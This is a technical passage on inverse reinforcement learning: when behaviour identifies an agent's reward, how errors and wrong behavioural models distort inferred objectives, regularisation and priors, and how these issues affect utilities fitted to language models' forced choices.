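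$$\frac{2|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ the assumed and true discount factors. This may seem to contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, but the bound grows with $R_{\max}$, and their counterexamples use very large rewards. For discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound is 8.9 for the hallway robot without the loan and over 4,000 with it. Without the loan, the actual divergence for a soft-optimal robot is about 0.00005, so the bound shows how the error scales but not how large it is.

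Hong and colleagues first simulated agents on three grids. The agent could head for a distant goal worth 3, past lava that would trap it, or for a nearer waypoint worth 1. It moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. Some agents underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too heavily. The analyst had to infer the value of the goal while assuming that the agent had neither bias. Small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward. On one grid, the error grew especially quickly as the agent's beliefs about the dynamics got worse, but the divergence did too, so it predicted the error better than the inaccuracy of the beliefs did.

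They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The analyst has to infer where the pad is. The simulated players either misjudged the engines' power or had not finished training. The undertrained players each had a fixed policy, whereas a real learner's policy changes during the recording. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on imperfect people also assumes a fixed policy, and studies how to infer preferences from an agent that is still learning.

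Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the game and trained a single policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the assumed model in steps from a near-optimal player to the imitation policy, the error in the inferred position fell. The error had to be small at the end, when the model matched the policy that had produced the data, so the useful finding is that they saw no sudden jumps along the way.

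Skalse and Abate object that a unique best-fitting reward rarely exists, that Euclidean distance can be small between rewards with opposite rankings, and that log-concavity is "a rather opaque condition". Hong and colleagues deliberately set uniqueness aside and list all three points as future work. The first two objections barely apply to the experiments, because the analyst infers only a single number within a known range. The experiments therefore don't test what happens when the reward has many free parameters and large shaping terms are possible. Hong and colleagues' results are more relevant to an analyst who uses a few well-chosen features, while Skalse and Abate's are more relevant to one who leaves the reward unrestricted.

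### When the way of planning is unknown too

An analyst who doubts every behavioural model might try to infer the model and the objective together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour cannot settle both. They describe an agent as a pair: a reward, and a *planner* that turns any reward into a policy. Every reward is compatible with every policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward is. Suppose a robot always walks to the workshop and repairs the chair. All these explanations fit:

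| How the robot plans | Sweep | Walk | Repair | Other job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises its total reward | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Minimises its total reward | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ignores its reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Observing the robot in more environments may not help, because a robot that minimises the negative of a reward acts just like one that maximises the reward in every environment. Someone who tries to act in the robot's interests could therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if any reward is possible, then for every policy there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

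Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the planner and reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The last three explanations in the table consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing both planner and reward also takes only a few extra symbols, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its negative.

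These arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation of human behaviour we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the policy alone, because it would have to specify the exact strength of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for wine or for chocolate. Their argument is mostly qualitative, and the conjecture need not hold for simpler agents. A soft-optimal planner is a short program, so the true explanation of a soft-optimal robot is short. But the reversed explanation is just as short, so the main problem remains.

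They conclude that an analyst needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't justify. The standard models already assume that $\beta$ is positive, meaning that the agent tends to choose what it values. This assumption is normative because, in a single choice, reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and the utilities leaves the probabilities unchanged.

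Later work has tried to learn planners using such assumptions. Shah and colleagues (2019) proposed learning an agent's biases from demonstrations in several similar tasks, but Hong and colleagues report that Shah's group concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues (2021) simulated many known biases. According to Skalse and Abate, wrong models of the agent caused large errors in the inferred reward in these simulations, and better models reduced the errors. When the analyst knows the type of bias, an irrational agent can reveal more about its reward than an optimal one.

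### Checks for a wrong model

A good fit is evidence for the model only if the model could have fit badly. With an unrestricted reward, the soft-optimal model can reproduce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, whatever discount factor the analyst assumes. A bad fit is possible only if the objective has fewer unknowns than the record has independent choice probabilities.

In that case, the analyst can look for patterns in the *residuals*, the differences between recorded and fitted behaviour. Suppose an agent chooses between two options in three situations, where the better option has 1, 2 or 4 more units of some good. Each unit is worth 1 and $\alpha=1$, but the agent picks at random 5 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes the exponential rule and has the same number of choices from each situation infers that each unit is worth 0.86.

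| Extra units | Recorded probability | Fitted probability | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.703 | +0.017 |
| 2 | 0.862 | 0.848 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 0.958 | 0.969 | −0.011 |

The agent chooses better than the fitted model predicts when the stakes are low and worse when they are high, as one would expect from occasional inattention. With 10,000 choices per situation, the residuals are between three and seven standard errors from zero. With 100 choices, they are all less than one standard error from zero, so the analyst would not notice the pattern.

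The agent may also have known something that the record leaves out. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a doctor's near-optimal decisions can look like mistakes if the dataset lacks observations the doctor had. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions appear optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation, though the decisions could still be real mistakes.

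Another check is to predict behaviour in situations that played no part in the inference. Holding out whole situations works better than holding out randomly chosen decisions, because a wrong model can predict more of the same behaviour very well. For example, an analyst who assumes that the two-room robot has a discount factor of 0.5 and earns nothing by moving infers rewards of 0.60 and 2.40 for staying, which fit the original record perfectly. If someone then locks the workshop door, this analyst predicts that the robot in the hallway will try the door on 35 per cent of its steps. The true figure is 27 per cent, and recording about 240 steps gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A model that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 would probably pass this test, but its inferred rewards are almost right.

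The analyst can also refit the record under rival models and compare the results. As the assumed discount factor goes from 0.5 to 0.95, the inferred reward for staying in the hallway rises from 0.60 to 1.04. If sampling noise gives a standard error of 0.05, a wrong discount factor could change the estimate far more than noise does, and reporting only the standard error would mislead readers. The robot prefers staying in the workshop under all these discount factors, so that conclusion is safer than either reward estimate. Agreement between rival models is reassuring only if they cover the ways the agent might plausibly differ from the assumed model. Held-out situations cannot be used to distinguish a planner and reward from their exact opposites, because both explanations always predict the same behaviour.

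## Reduce the sensitivity with new situations, priors and regularisation

If the condition number is large, an analyst can either record the agent in new situations where its behaviour responds more strongly to the weak directions, or add assumptions about the objective to the existing data. Both reduce drift, but assumptions do so even when they are false.

The driver's behaviour in heavy traffic responds with strength 1 to the sum of the weights for speed and safety, and with strength 0.01 to their difference. If the true weights are (1.71, 0.29), the driver cares roughly six times as much about speed as about safety, and the objective has a component of 1.41 in the strong direction and 1 in the weak one. An error of 0.01 in the observed behaviour along the weak direction moves the inferred weak component by 1. Depending on the sign of the error, the analyst infers weights of (1, 1) or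 (2.41, −0.41), so the driver seems either to care equally about both or to dislike safety.

If the analyst also records the driver on an empty road in fog, one measurement there changes by 0.5 when the weak component changes by 1. The same error of 0.01 then moves the inferred component by 0.02, and the condition number of the combined data falls from 100 to 2. To get this precision from traffic alone, the analyst would have to reduce the noise by a factor of 50, which for sampling noise takes 2,500 times as many records.

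### A second environment or discount factor

New situations can also reveal directions that were completely unidentifiable before. For example, the two-room robot behaves identically under the rewards (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 8, 0, −11) while the workshop door is open, but we can distinguish them from even a short record of its behaviour with the door locked.

Cao and colleagues prove a general result for soft-optimal agents. Suppose the analyst knows an agent's policy in two environments, and the agent has the same reward in both. A change to the reward stays hidden only if it is a shaping term in both environments, which means that some functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ satisfy

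$$w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')]=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s')]$$

for every state and action. The tildes mark the discount factor and dynamics of the second environment. If the equation holds only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition a computer can check. With $n$ states, a matrix built from the two sets of discounted transition probabilities must have rank $2n-1$. If the environments differ only in the discount factor, the differences between the actions' transition probabilities must have rank $n-1$. The two-room robot meets this condition because staying and moving lead to different rooms, so two discount factors would be enough even with the door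 open.

Some directions of the reward can't be identified, however many environments the analyst tries. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable if the state includes a variable that evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, as the rain does in the earlier delivery example. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't influence that variable.

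The analyst also has to know each expert's discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines the case where these are unknown. In a toy domain with two experts, every pair of assumed discount factors led to exactly one reward, up to a constant, that reproduced both policies, but about 40 per cent of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. Finding a unique reward is therefore no evidence that the assumed discount factors are right. With the full set of experts, only the true discount factors could reproduce the behaviour, so adding experts can reveal a wrong assumption.

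### The angle between environments

A rank condition tests whether two environments identify the reward, but an analyst with noisy data also needs to know how well they identify it. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where the condition holds but the inference fails. An agent gets a reward of 1 per step in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, its actions don't affect which state it moves to. In the second, one action in state 0 raises the probability of staying there by $\beta$.

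The rank condition holds for any positive $\beta$. But with $\beta=0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent takes that action 49.8 per cent of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward would take it 50.2 per cent. The analyst would need about 50,000 choices just to make the sampling error as small as the difference between either figure and 50 per cent. Confusing the two rewards matters in a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to leave state 1. The real agent leaves 34 per cent of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward leaves 64 per cent of the time.

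The problem is that behaviour in the two environments fails to reveal almost the same changes to the reward. For a robot with two rooms and two actions, the shaping terms of each environment form a plane in the four-dimensional space of rewards. Both planes contain the constant rewards, so they meet along a line. The *second principal angle* is the angle between the planes at this line, like the angle between the covers of an open book.

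Suppose the analyst has inferred the reward in each environment to within a distance $\bar\varepsilon$, ignoring shaping terms. Seen along the spine, each record confines the true reward to a strip of half-width $\bar\varepsilon$. Two strips that cross at an angle $\theta$ overlap in a diamond. Its far corners lie $\bar\varepsilon/\sin(\theta/2)$ from its centre, and this distance is the largest possible error in the reward, up to a constant. The table gives this error for the two-room robot with $\bar\varepsilon=0.027$, when the first record has a discount factor of 0.9 and an open door.

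| Second record | Angle | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.91 | 0.3° | 9.8 |
| Discount factor 0.8 | 3.3° | 0.93 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 15° | 0.20 |
| Discount factor 0.9, door locked | 42° | 0.075 |

All four satisfy the rank condition, but a discount factor of 0.91 is useless in practice. Cao and colleagues had already noted that the stability of the inferred reward depends on the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest. They use the second smallest because the smallest is zero, as the reward is determined only up to a constant. An analyst can use the angle to see how to improve this stability.

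Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this geometry to bound the loss when someone optimises the inferred reward in any new environment. The bound is proportional to $1/\sin^2(\theta/2)$, so halving a small angle quadruples it. The constant in front is too large for the bound to give a useful numerical estimate of the loss. For example, with entropy bonuses, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and $\alpha=1$, the constant contains a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million.

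Their experiment supports the trend. Two experts crossed a simulated grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. As the wind got stronger, the angle increased and the inferred reward came closer to the true one. The inferred reward also worked better on a grid with a south wind and on a windless grid with rearranged controls.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward inferred from a single record in one environment transfers to another if the *largest* principal angle between the two environments is small. The reward is therefore best reused in an environment that resembles the original, even though more data would be most useful from one that differs from it.

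### Choosing where to look

If demonstrations are hard to collect, the analyst can calculate which environment to try next. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the curvature matrix $H$, summed over all records so far, to measure the information about each direction. Its method tries every available environment once, then repeatedly picks the one that offers the most information relative to what the analyst already has in the same directions. For the driver, another session in traffic would double the information about the weak direction, while a session in fog would multiply it by about 2,500.

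In simulations with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial round needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 spread evenly over the mazes. The method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random there, which showed that all the ordinary squares were worth the same. Choosing between environments made no difference when they all revealed the same things about the reward.

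The guarantee for a new environment has two terms. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from directions that none of the available environments covers, and more demonstrations can't reduce it.

Data from other agents can help too. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies many agents with different rewards in one environment, such as commuters who value speed, cost and space differently. It assumes that a few shared patterns explain all the agents' log-odds. Suppose there is one pattern, and Anna's log-odds for taking the train are 1 on weekdays and 2 at weekends. If Ben's are 0.5 on weekdays, the analyst can infer that they are 1 at weekends without seeing him travel then.

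How well this works depends on the *coverage coefficient*:

$$c_0=\min_\Delta\frac{\sum_{i,s}d_{i,s}\,\|\Delta_{i,s}\|^2}{\sum_{i,s}\|\Delta_{i,s}\|^2}$$

Here $d_{i,s}$ is the share of the data from agent $i$ in state $s$, and $\Delta_{i,s}$ is the error in that agent's log-odds there. The minimum is over errors that are plausible given the shared patterns. The coefficient is small if some plausible error falls mostly where there are few data. Without shared patterns, it would be zero if even one agent had no data in one state. The bound on the error in the log-odds is proportional to $1/c_0$.

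Tran and colleagues tested whether the direction observations inform matters more than the number of observations. In selected states, they deleted observations from the agents who contributed most to one direction of the shared patterns, and in matched states they deleted the same number without targeting a direction. The error in the targeted direction grew steadily with the number of deletions, and most of the additional error relative to the matched states was in that direction. This supports the mechanism but does not test whether errors grow as $1/c_0$.

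Pooling relies on two assumptions. The first, that the patterns are shared, is an approximation that the analyst can check against observed choices. The second is needed because all the agents act in the same environment, so their data can't remove potential shaping. To deal with this, Tran and colleagues assume that they know a weighted average of the rewards in each state.

### Tikhonov regularisation

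If new data are unavailable, the analyst can make the inference less sensitive by penalising large weights. Tikhonov regularisation chooses the $x$ that minimises

$$\|Ax-y\|^2+\lambda^2\|x\|^2$$

In a direction with singular value $\sigma$, the ordinary inverse multiplies the data by $1/\sigma$. The regularised inverse multiplies them by $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda^2)$, which stays small when $\sigma$ is close to zero, but it recovers only a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda^2)$ of the true component.

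With $\lambda=0.1$, an error of 0.01 moves the driver's weak component by only 0.0099, but regularisation also discards 99 per cent of that component. Even from exact measurements, the analyst infers weights of about (1.00, 0.98), so a driver who cares six times as much about speed seems to care almost equally about both.

| Method | Condition number | Drift in weak component | Bias in weak component |
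|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic only | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic and fog | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Traffic only, $\lambda=0.01$ | 50 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Traffic only, $\lambda=0.1$ | 1 | 0.0099 | −0.99 |

The condition number in the regularised rows is for the map from data to inferred weights. At $\lambda=0.1$ it is 1, the best possible value, because this map multiplies errors in both directions by 0.99. An analyst who looked only at the condition number and the drift would choose the bottom row, which gives nearly the same wrong answer every week.

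The simulation test described earlier may also miss the problem, because it treats the inferred objective as the true one, and that objective has almost no weak component left to lose. The analyst should therefore also run the test with objectives that have a substantial weak component, such as (1.71, 0.29).

Tuning $\lambda$ helps only a little. If the true component is 1, the best choice is $\lambda=0.01$, which gives a drift and a bias of 0.5 each. The combined root-mean-square error is 0.71, compared with 1 for no regularisation and 0.02 for the session in fog. But regularisation works well when the assumption behind it is nearly true. If the true weights had been (1, 1), there would have been no weak component to discard, and $\lambda=0.1$ would have beaten the session in fog.

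Schönlieb and Shumaylov present a theorem that covers Tikhonov's penalty and other strongly convex ones. The penalised problem always has exactly one solution, which depends continuously on the data, so the problem meets all of Hadamard's requirements. If the noise shrinks to zero and the analyst reduces the penalty's strength at a suitable rate, the solution approaches the one with the smallest penalty among those that fit exact data. Perfect data would therefore correct the bias in the driver's weights, but in an unidentifiable direction the penalty still determines the answer, however good the data are.

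A constraint can have a similar effect. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) adds a linear normalisation to rule out trivial cost functions. This makes the inferred cost function more meaningful but does not add information about the agent.

### Priors and posteriors

Bayesian inference makes the assumption explicit. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over objectives, and combines it with the data to get a *posterior*. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, and the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, the most probable objective is the Tikhonov solution with $\lambda=s/\tau$. For the driver, $\lambda=0.1$ corresponds to $\tau=0.1$. Choosing this penalty amounts to assuming that the weak component is probably within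 0.2 of zero, but its true value was 1.

The posterior also includes a measure of uncertainty. The table gives the posterior mean and standard deviation of the weak component when the measurements happen to be exact but the analyst allows for noise of 0.01.

| Prior standard deviation | Traffic only | Traffic and fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 ± 0.10 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 ± 0.71 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
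| 10 | 0.99 ± 1.00 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

With traffic alone, the answer depends mainly on the prior, and the narrowest prior gives a confident wrong answer. With both records, all three priors lead to nearly the same result. Repeating the inference under several priors is therefore a good way to find out what the data determine. If the singular value were exactly zero, the posterior would just repeat the prior. (If the prior links that component to others, learning about the others can shift it, but only through the assumed link.)

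A posterior can change gradually when a single best estimate jumps. Suppose two objectives, 2 and 8, have posterior probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, so the most probable objective is 2. If a slight error swaps the two probabilities, the most probable objective becomes 8, but only 2 per cent of the posterior probability moves.

The posterior mean can also be finite when the best fit is infinite. If an agent chooses between two options 100 times and picks the less favoured option once, the best-fitting utility difference is 4.60 with $\alpha=1$. If it never picks that option, the best fit is infinite. With a uniform prior on the choice probability, the posterior means of the utility difference are 4.18 and 5.19, respectively.

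*On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems* (Latz, 2019) shows that this stability is general. When the data are finitely many numbers with ordinary Gaussian noise, the posterior exists, is unique and depends continuously on the data for any forward map, even one whose workings the analyst doesn't know. *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) extends stability results to priors that give extreme objectives much more weight than a Gaussian does.

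Well-posedness in this sense requires so little that it is weak evidence about an inferred objective. It holds even if the data contain no information and the posterior equals the prior. Earlier work required the stronger condition that small changes in the data move the posterior at most in proportion. Latz drops this condition and acknowledges that the analyst can then no longer use the size of the error to calculate how far the posterior moves. Latz considers this tolerable in most applications, but an analyst who wants to predict drift needs that calculation.

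Other critics argue that stability under changes in the data is the wrong thing to check. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) gives conditions under which arbitrarily small changes to the prior and the model can change a quantity's posterior value by an arbitrarily large amount. Suppose the analyst moves one millionth of the prior's weight to a new family of objectives that makes the exact record a billion times more probable than the old prior did. The new family then receives 99.9 per cent of the posterior.

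*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) gives explicit bounds on how far the posterior can move when the prior or the likelihood changes slightly. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches in Bayesian sequential learning* (2025) proves a bound for changes of any size to the prior. The constant in this bound depends on the *evidence*, the probability that the prior and model together gave to the observed data. This fits the example, where the old prior made the record very improbable. According to *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025), stability under changes in the likelihood also implies stability under errors in the forward map, given suitable assumptions about the noise.

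The extreme cases need a model that can single out the exact record, which is hard when the record is a short series of choices among a few options. If a change to the model alters each choice probability by at most 0.001, and every recorded choice had a probability of at least 0.1, the probability of a whole record of 100 choices changes by less than a factor of 3. Long records of precise movements are more sensitive to such changes, so an analyst who uses them should vary the model as well as the prior.

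### Predictions that every fitting objective shares

An analyst who cannot identify the objective may still be able to predict behaviour. The traffic record determines the sum of the driver's weights well, so any prediction that depends only on the sum is reliable, even if the difference between the weights is very uncertain.

Rolland and colleagues apply this idea to new environments. Every reward that fits the experts in two environments leads to the right policy in a third if every reward change that is hidden in both of the first two is also hidden in the third. The analyst can check this condition from the dynamics alone, without identifying the reward.

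*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reports a similar result for controllers that plan several steps ahead, carry out the first action and then plan again. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the first action is always $u=Ms+b$, where the cost determines $M$ and $b$. So if two costs predict the same actions at the observed states, they also predict the same actions throughout the *affine hull* of those states. The affine hull of two points is the line through them, and the affine hull of three points not on a line is the plane through them.

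Suppose an analyst has seen how a controller pushes a cart at rest at positions 0 and 1. Every cost function that fits these observations predicts the same push for a cart at rest at any other position, but their predictions may differ for a moving cart. If one gives a response of 1.0 per unit of velocity and another gives 1.3, their predictions differ by 0.6 at a velocity of 2. In general, the prediction error is at most the size of the error in $M$ times the distance from the affine hull of the observed states.

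The theorem assumes exact observations, and the affine hull extends far beyond the data. If each of the two recorded pushes has an independent error of 0.01, the typical error in the predicted push at position 10 is 0.13. An analyst with noisy data should therefore also calculate the sensitivity of each prediction.

The guarantee also requires the planning horizon to stay the same. In a simulation by Jin and colleagues, the cost function had three unknown parameters but the controller's policy had only two, so even exact observations could not determine the cost function. The inferred cost function predicted actions perfectly at the original horizon of 10 steps. When the horizon changed to 4 and then 2 steps, the average errors were 0.16 and 0.38. Adding 5 per cent noise to the recorded actions hardly changed these errors (0.14 and 0.35), so most of the error came from the ambiguity. A policy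 fitted directly to the exact actions had much larger errors, of 0.70 and 1.86. An imperfectly identified objective can therefore still predict behaviour better than a fitted policy when the agent's circumstances change.

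## Apply the procedure to language models

An analyst can question a language model thousands of times, so sampling noise is easier to reduce than in records of drivers or doctors. The harder problems are deciding which of the model's text counts as a choice and whether the model would choose the same way if the question were presented differently. Researchers have inferred objectives from answers to forced-choice questions and from pairs of outputs written before and after a round of training.

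### Utilities fitted to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They labelled the two outcomes in each prompt A and B, and told the model to answer with the letter of the one it would prefer. They asked most questions ten times with the outcomes in each order and averaged the results.

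Their behavioural model is Thurstonian. Each time the language model considers an outcome $x$, it draws a utility from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and it picks the outcome with the higher draw. The forward map is therefore

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma(x)^2+\sigma(y)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its two unidentifiable directions are a constant added to every mean and a common scaling of all the means and standard deviations.

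Testing all 124,750 pairs would take a lot of computation, so Mazeika and colleagues start with a random selection, fit the utilities, and then repeatedly add pairs whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes have rarely been compared. They judge the fit by how well it predicts choices left out of the fitting, and find that accuracy is higher for more capable language models. To measure stability, they correlate the utilities from different versions of the questions. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the correlations stay high when they change the language, punctuation, phrasing or option labels, and when they insert long software logs before the question. They do not report a condition number or amplification factor.

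Small errors in utilities can change a conclusion substantially even when the utilities correlate highly between repetitions of a study. One of the study's best-known results is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such exchange rates, the researchers fit a curve $a\ln N+b$ to the utility of $N$ lives from each country. In an invented example, suppose that $a=0.2$ for both countries and that the same number of lives has a utility 0.46 higher for one than for the other. The exchange rate is then $e^{0.46/0.2}$, or about 10. An error of 0.1 in the gap would change it to about 6 or 16. But if the utilities of all the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1.5, independent errors of 0.1 would still leave the utilities from two repetitions with a correlation above 0.99.

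### Why near-certain choices make utilities fragile

The algebra is simpler if the exponential rule with $\alpha=1$ replaces the normal distributions. For pairs, statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If the analyst asks about outcomes $i$ and $j$ a total of $n_{ij}$ times, the expected number of wins for $i$ rises at the rate $n_{ij}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ as its utility increases, and falls at the same rate as the utility of $j$ increases. Adding up all the questions gives the derivative matrix

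$$H_{ii}=\sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}),\qquad H_{ij}=-n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$$

To first order, the covariance of the fitted utilities is the pseudo-inverse of $H$. A question about a near tie contributes 0.25 to $H$, but a question that the model answers the same way 99 per cent of the time contributes only 0.0099.

Suppose there are two good outcomes and two bad ones. The model is indifferent within each group, prefers any good outcome to any bad one 99 per cent of the time, and answers 20 questions about each of the six pairs. The nonzero singular values of $H$ are 0.79, 10.4 and 10.4, so the condition number is 13. The gap between the groups is 4.6, with a standard error of 1.1. There is a 45 per cent chance that the model prefers the good outcome in all 80 comparisons between a good outcome and a bad one, in which case the fitted gap is infinite.

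Adding a fifth outcome halfway between the groups helps a great deal. Asking 20 questions comparing it with each of the other four reduces the standard error to 0.64 and the chance of an infinite gap to about 2 per cent. Using the same 80 questions for more comparisons of good outcomes with bad ones would reduce them only to 0.79 and 20 per cent. The method of Mazeika and colleagues tends to find such intermediate outcomes because it looks for pairs with similar means.

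Fragility is worse when the analyst predicts a comparison that nobody has tested. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study preference models trained on a subset of pairs. In their example, option $i$ beats option $k$ 99 per cent of the time and option $j$ beats $k$ 98 per cent of the time. The odds are 99 and 49, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with odds of $99/49$, or 67 per cent of the time. If the first figure were 98.01 per cent, the prediction would be 50 per cent, and if it were 99.99 per cent, the prediction would be 99.5 per cent. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the last figure, but their formula gives 0.995.)

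The amplification factor at 99 per cent is 101, as in the earlier two-option example. At a prediction of 67 per cent, a change in log-odds moves the probability by 0.22 times as much, so the sensitivity is 101 times 0.22, or about 22. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit in the Bradley–Terry model, or in any similar model where the probability depends smoothly on the difference between two utilities. But strong preferences don't always make the sensitivity high. If $i$ beats $k$ 99 per cent of the time and $k$ beats $j$ 98 per cent of the time, $i$ is almost certain to beat $j$, and the sensitivity is only 0.02. The sensitivity is high when two strong options are ranked by their results against a weak one, just as it is hard to tell which of two grandmasters is better from their games against a novice.

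Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial preferences between dogs, cats and birds. They set the first animal to be preferred to the second 99 per cent of the time and varied how often the second was preferred to the third. No example compared the first with the third. The trained model's preference between those two swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some of the large swings occurred outside the region where the theory predicts high sensitivity. The researchers think existing biases in the model or difficulties in training may explain this. The experiment therefore supports the general warning better than the exact formula.

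They present the choice as a trade-off between representing strong preferences faithfully and keeping predictions stable. Asking for rankings of three or more options shrinks the sensitive region, but they cost more to collect. If the analyst can still question the model, it is simpler to compare $i$ with $j$ directly.

### Sampling, option order and wording

Suppose a model chooses an option in 90 per cent of 200 trials when the prompt lists it first, and in 70 per cent of another 200 trials when the prompt lists it second.

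| Position of the option | Chosen | Log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 2.20 | 0.24 |
| Second | 70% | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The log-odds differ by 1.35, almost five times the standard error of the difference, so order affects the result far more than sampling error does. More trials would shrink the standard errors but not this difference. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) make the same point about surveys of people in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, noting that a tendency to pick the first or last item does not shrink as the sample grows.

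After presenting the options in both orders, the analyst can average either the probabilities or the log-odds, and the results differ. The average probability is 80 per cent, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, whereas the average of the two log-odds is 1.52. Averaging the log-odds is right if position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever option comes first.

The choice matters much more when the effect of position is strong. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They interpret always picking "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and average the two orders, which gives each option 50 per cent. They support this by showing that averaging improves the fitted utilities' predictions of held-out choices.

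A weak preference hidden by a strong position effect could also explain these answers. Suppose a model prefers one option by 1 unit of log-odds, and position adds 5 units to whichever option comes first. The model then picks its preferred option 99.8 per cent of the time when it comes first and 1.8 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average is 50.8 per cent, which looks like indifference. Without the position effect, the model would pick that option 73 per cent of the time. With ten trials in each order, there is an 81 per cent chance that all twenty answers are "A", and the analyst can't tell a weak preference from none in such a record. Mazeika and colleagues saw these order effects in near ties, which the adaptive method selects.

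Wording is a third source of noise. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which infers film preferences from forced choices, warns that models' answers can vary with format and phrasing and calls for stability checks. If the log-odds vary between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 0.5, more trials with a single wording can't reduce the uncertainty below 0.5. Spreading the trials over 25 wordings reduces the uncertainty from this source to 0.1.

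Averaging makes less sense when the wording changes the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the forced-choice method on five models with 50 outcomes. They asked each model the bare question, and also had it make the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rankings from two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least one pair of contexts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions in the school-essay context, and for none with the bare question.

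A separate experiment, on preferences between countries, compared sources of variation in Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the context produced a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, against 3 of 30 for paraphrasing and 8 of 150 for changing the temperature. At the 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce about 7 or 8 in 150, so there is no sign that temperature mattered.

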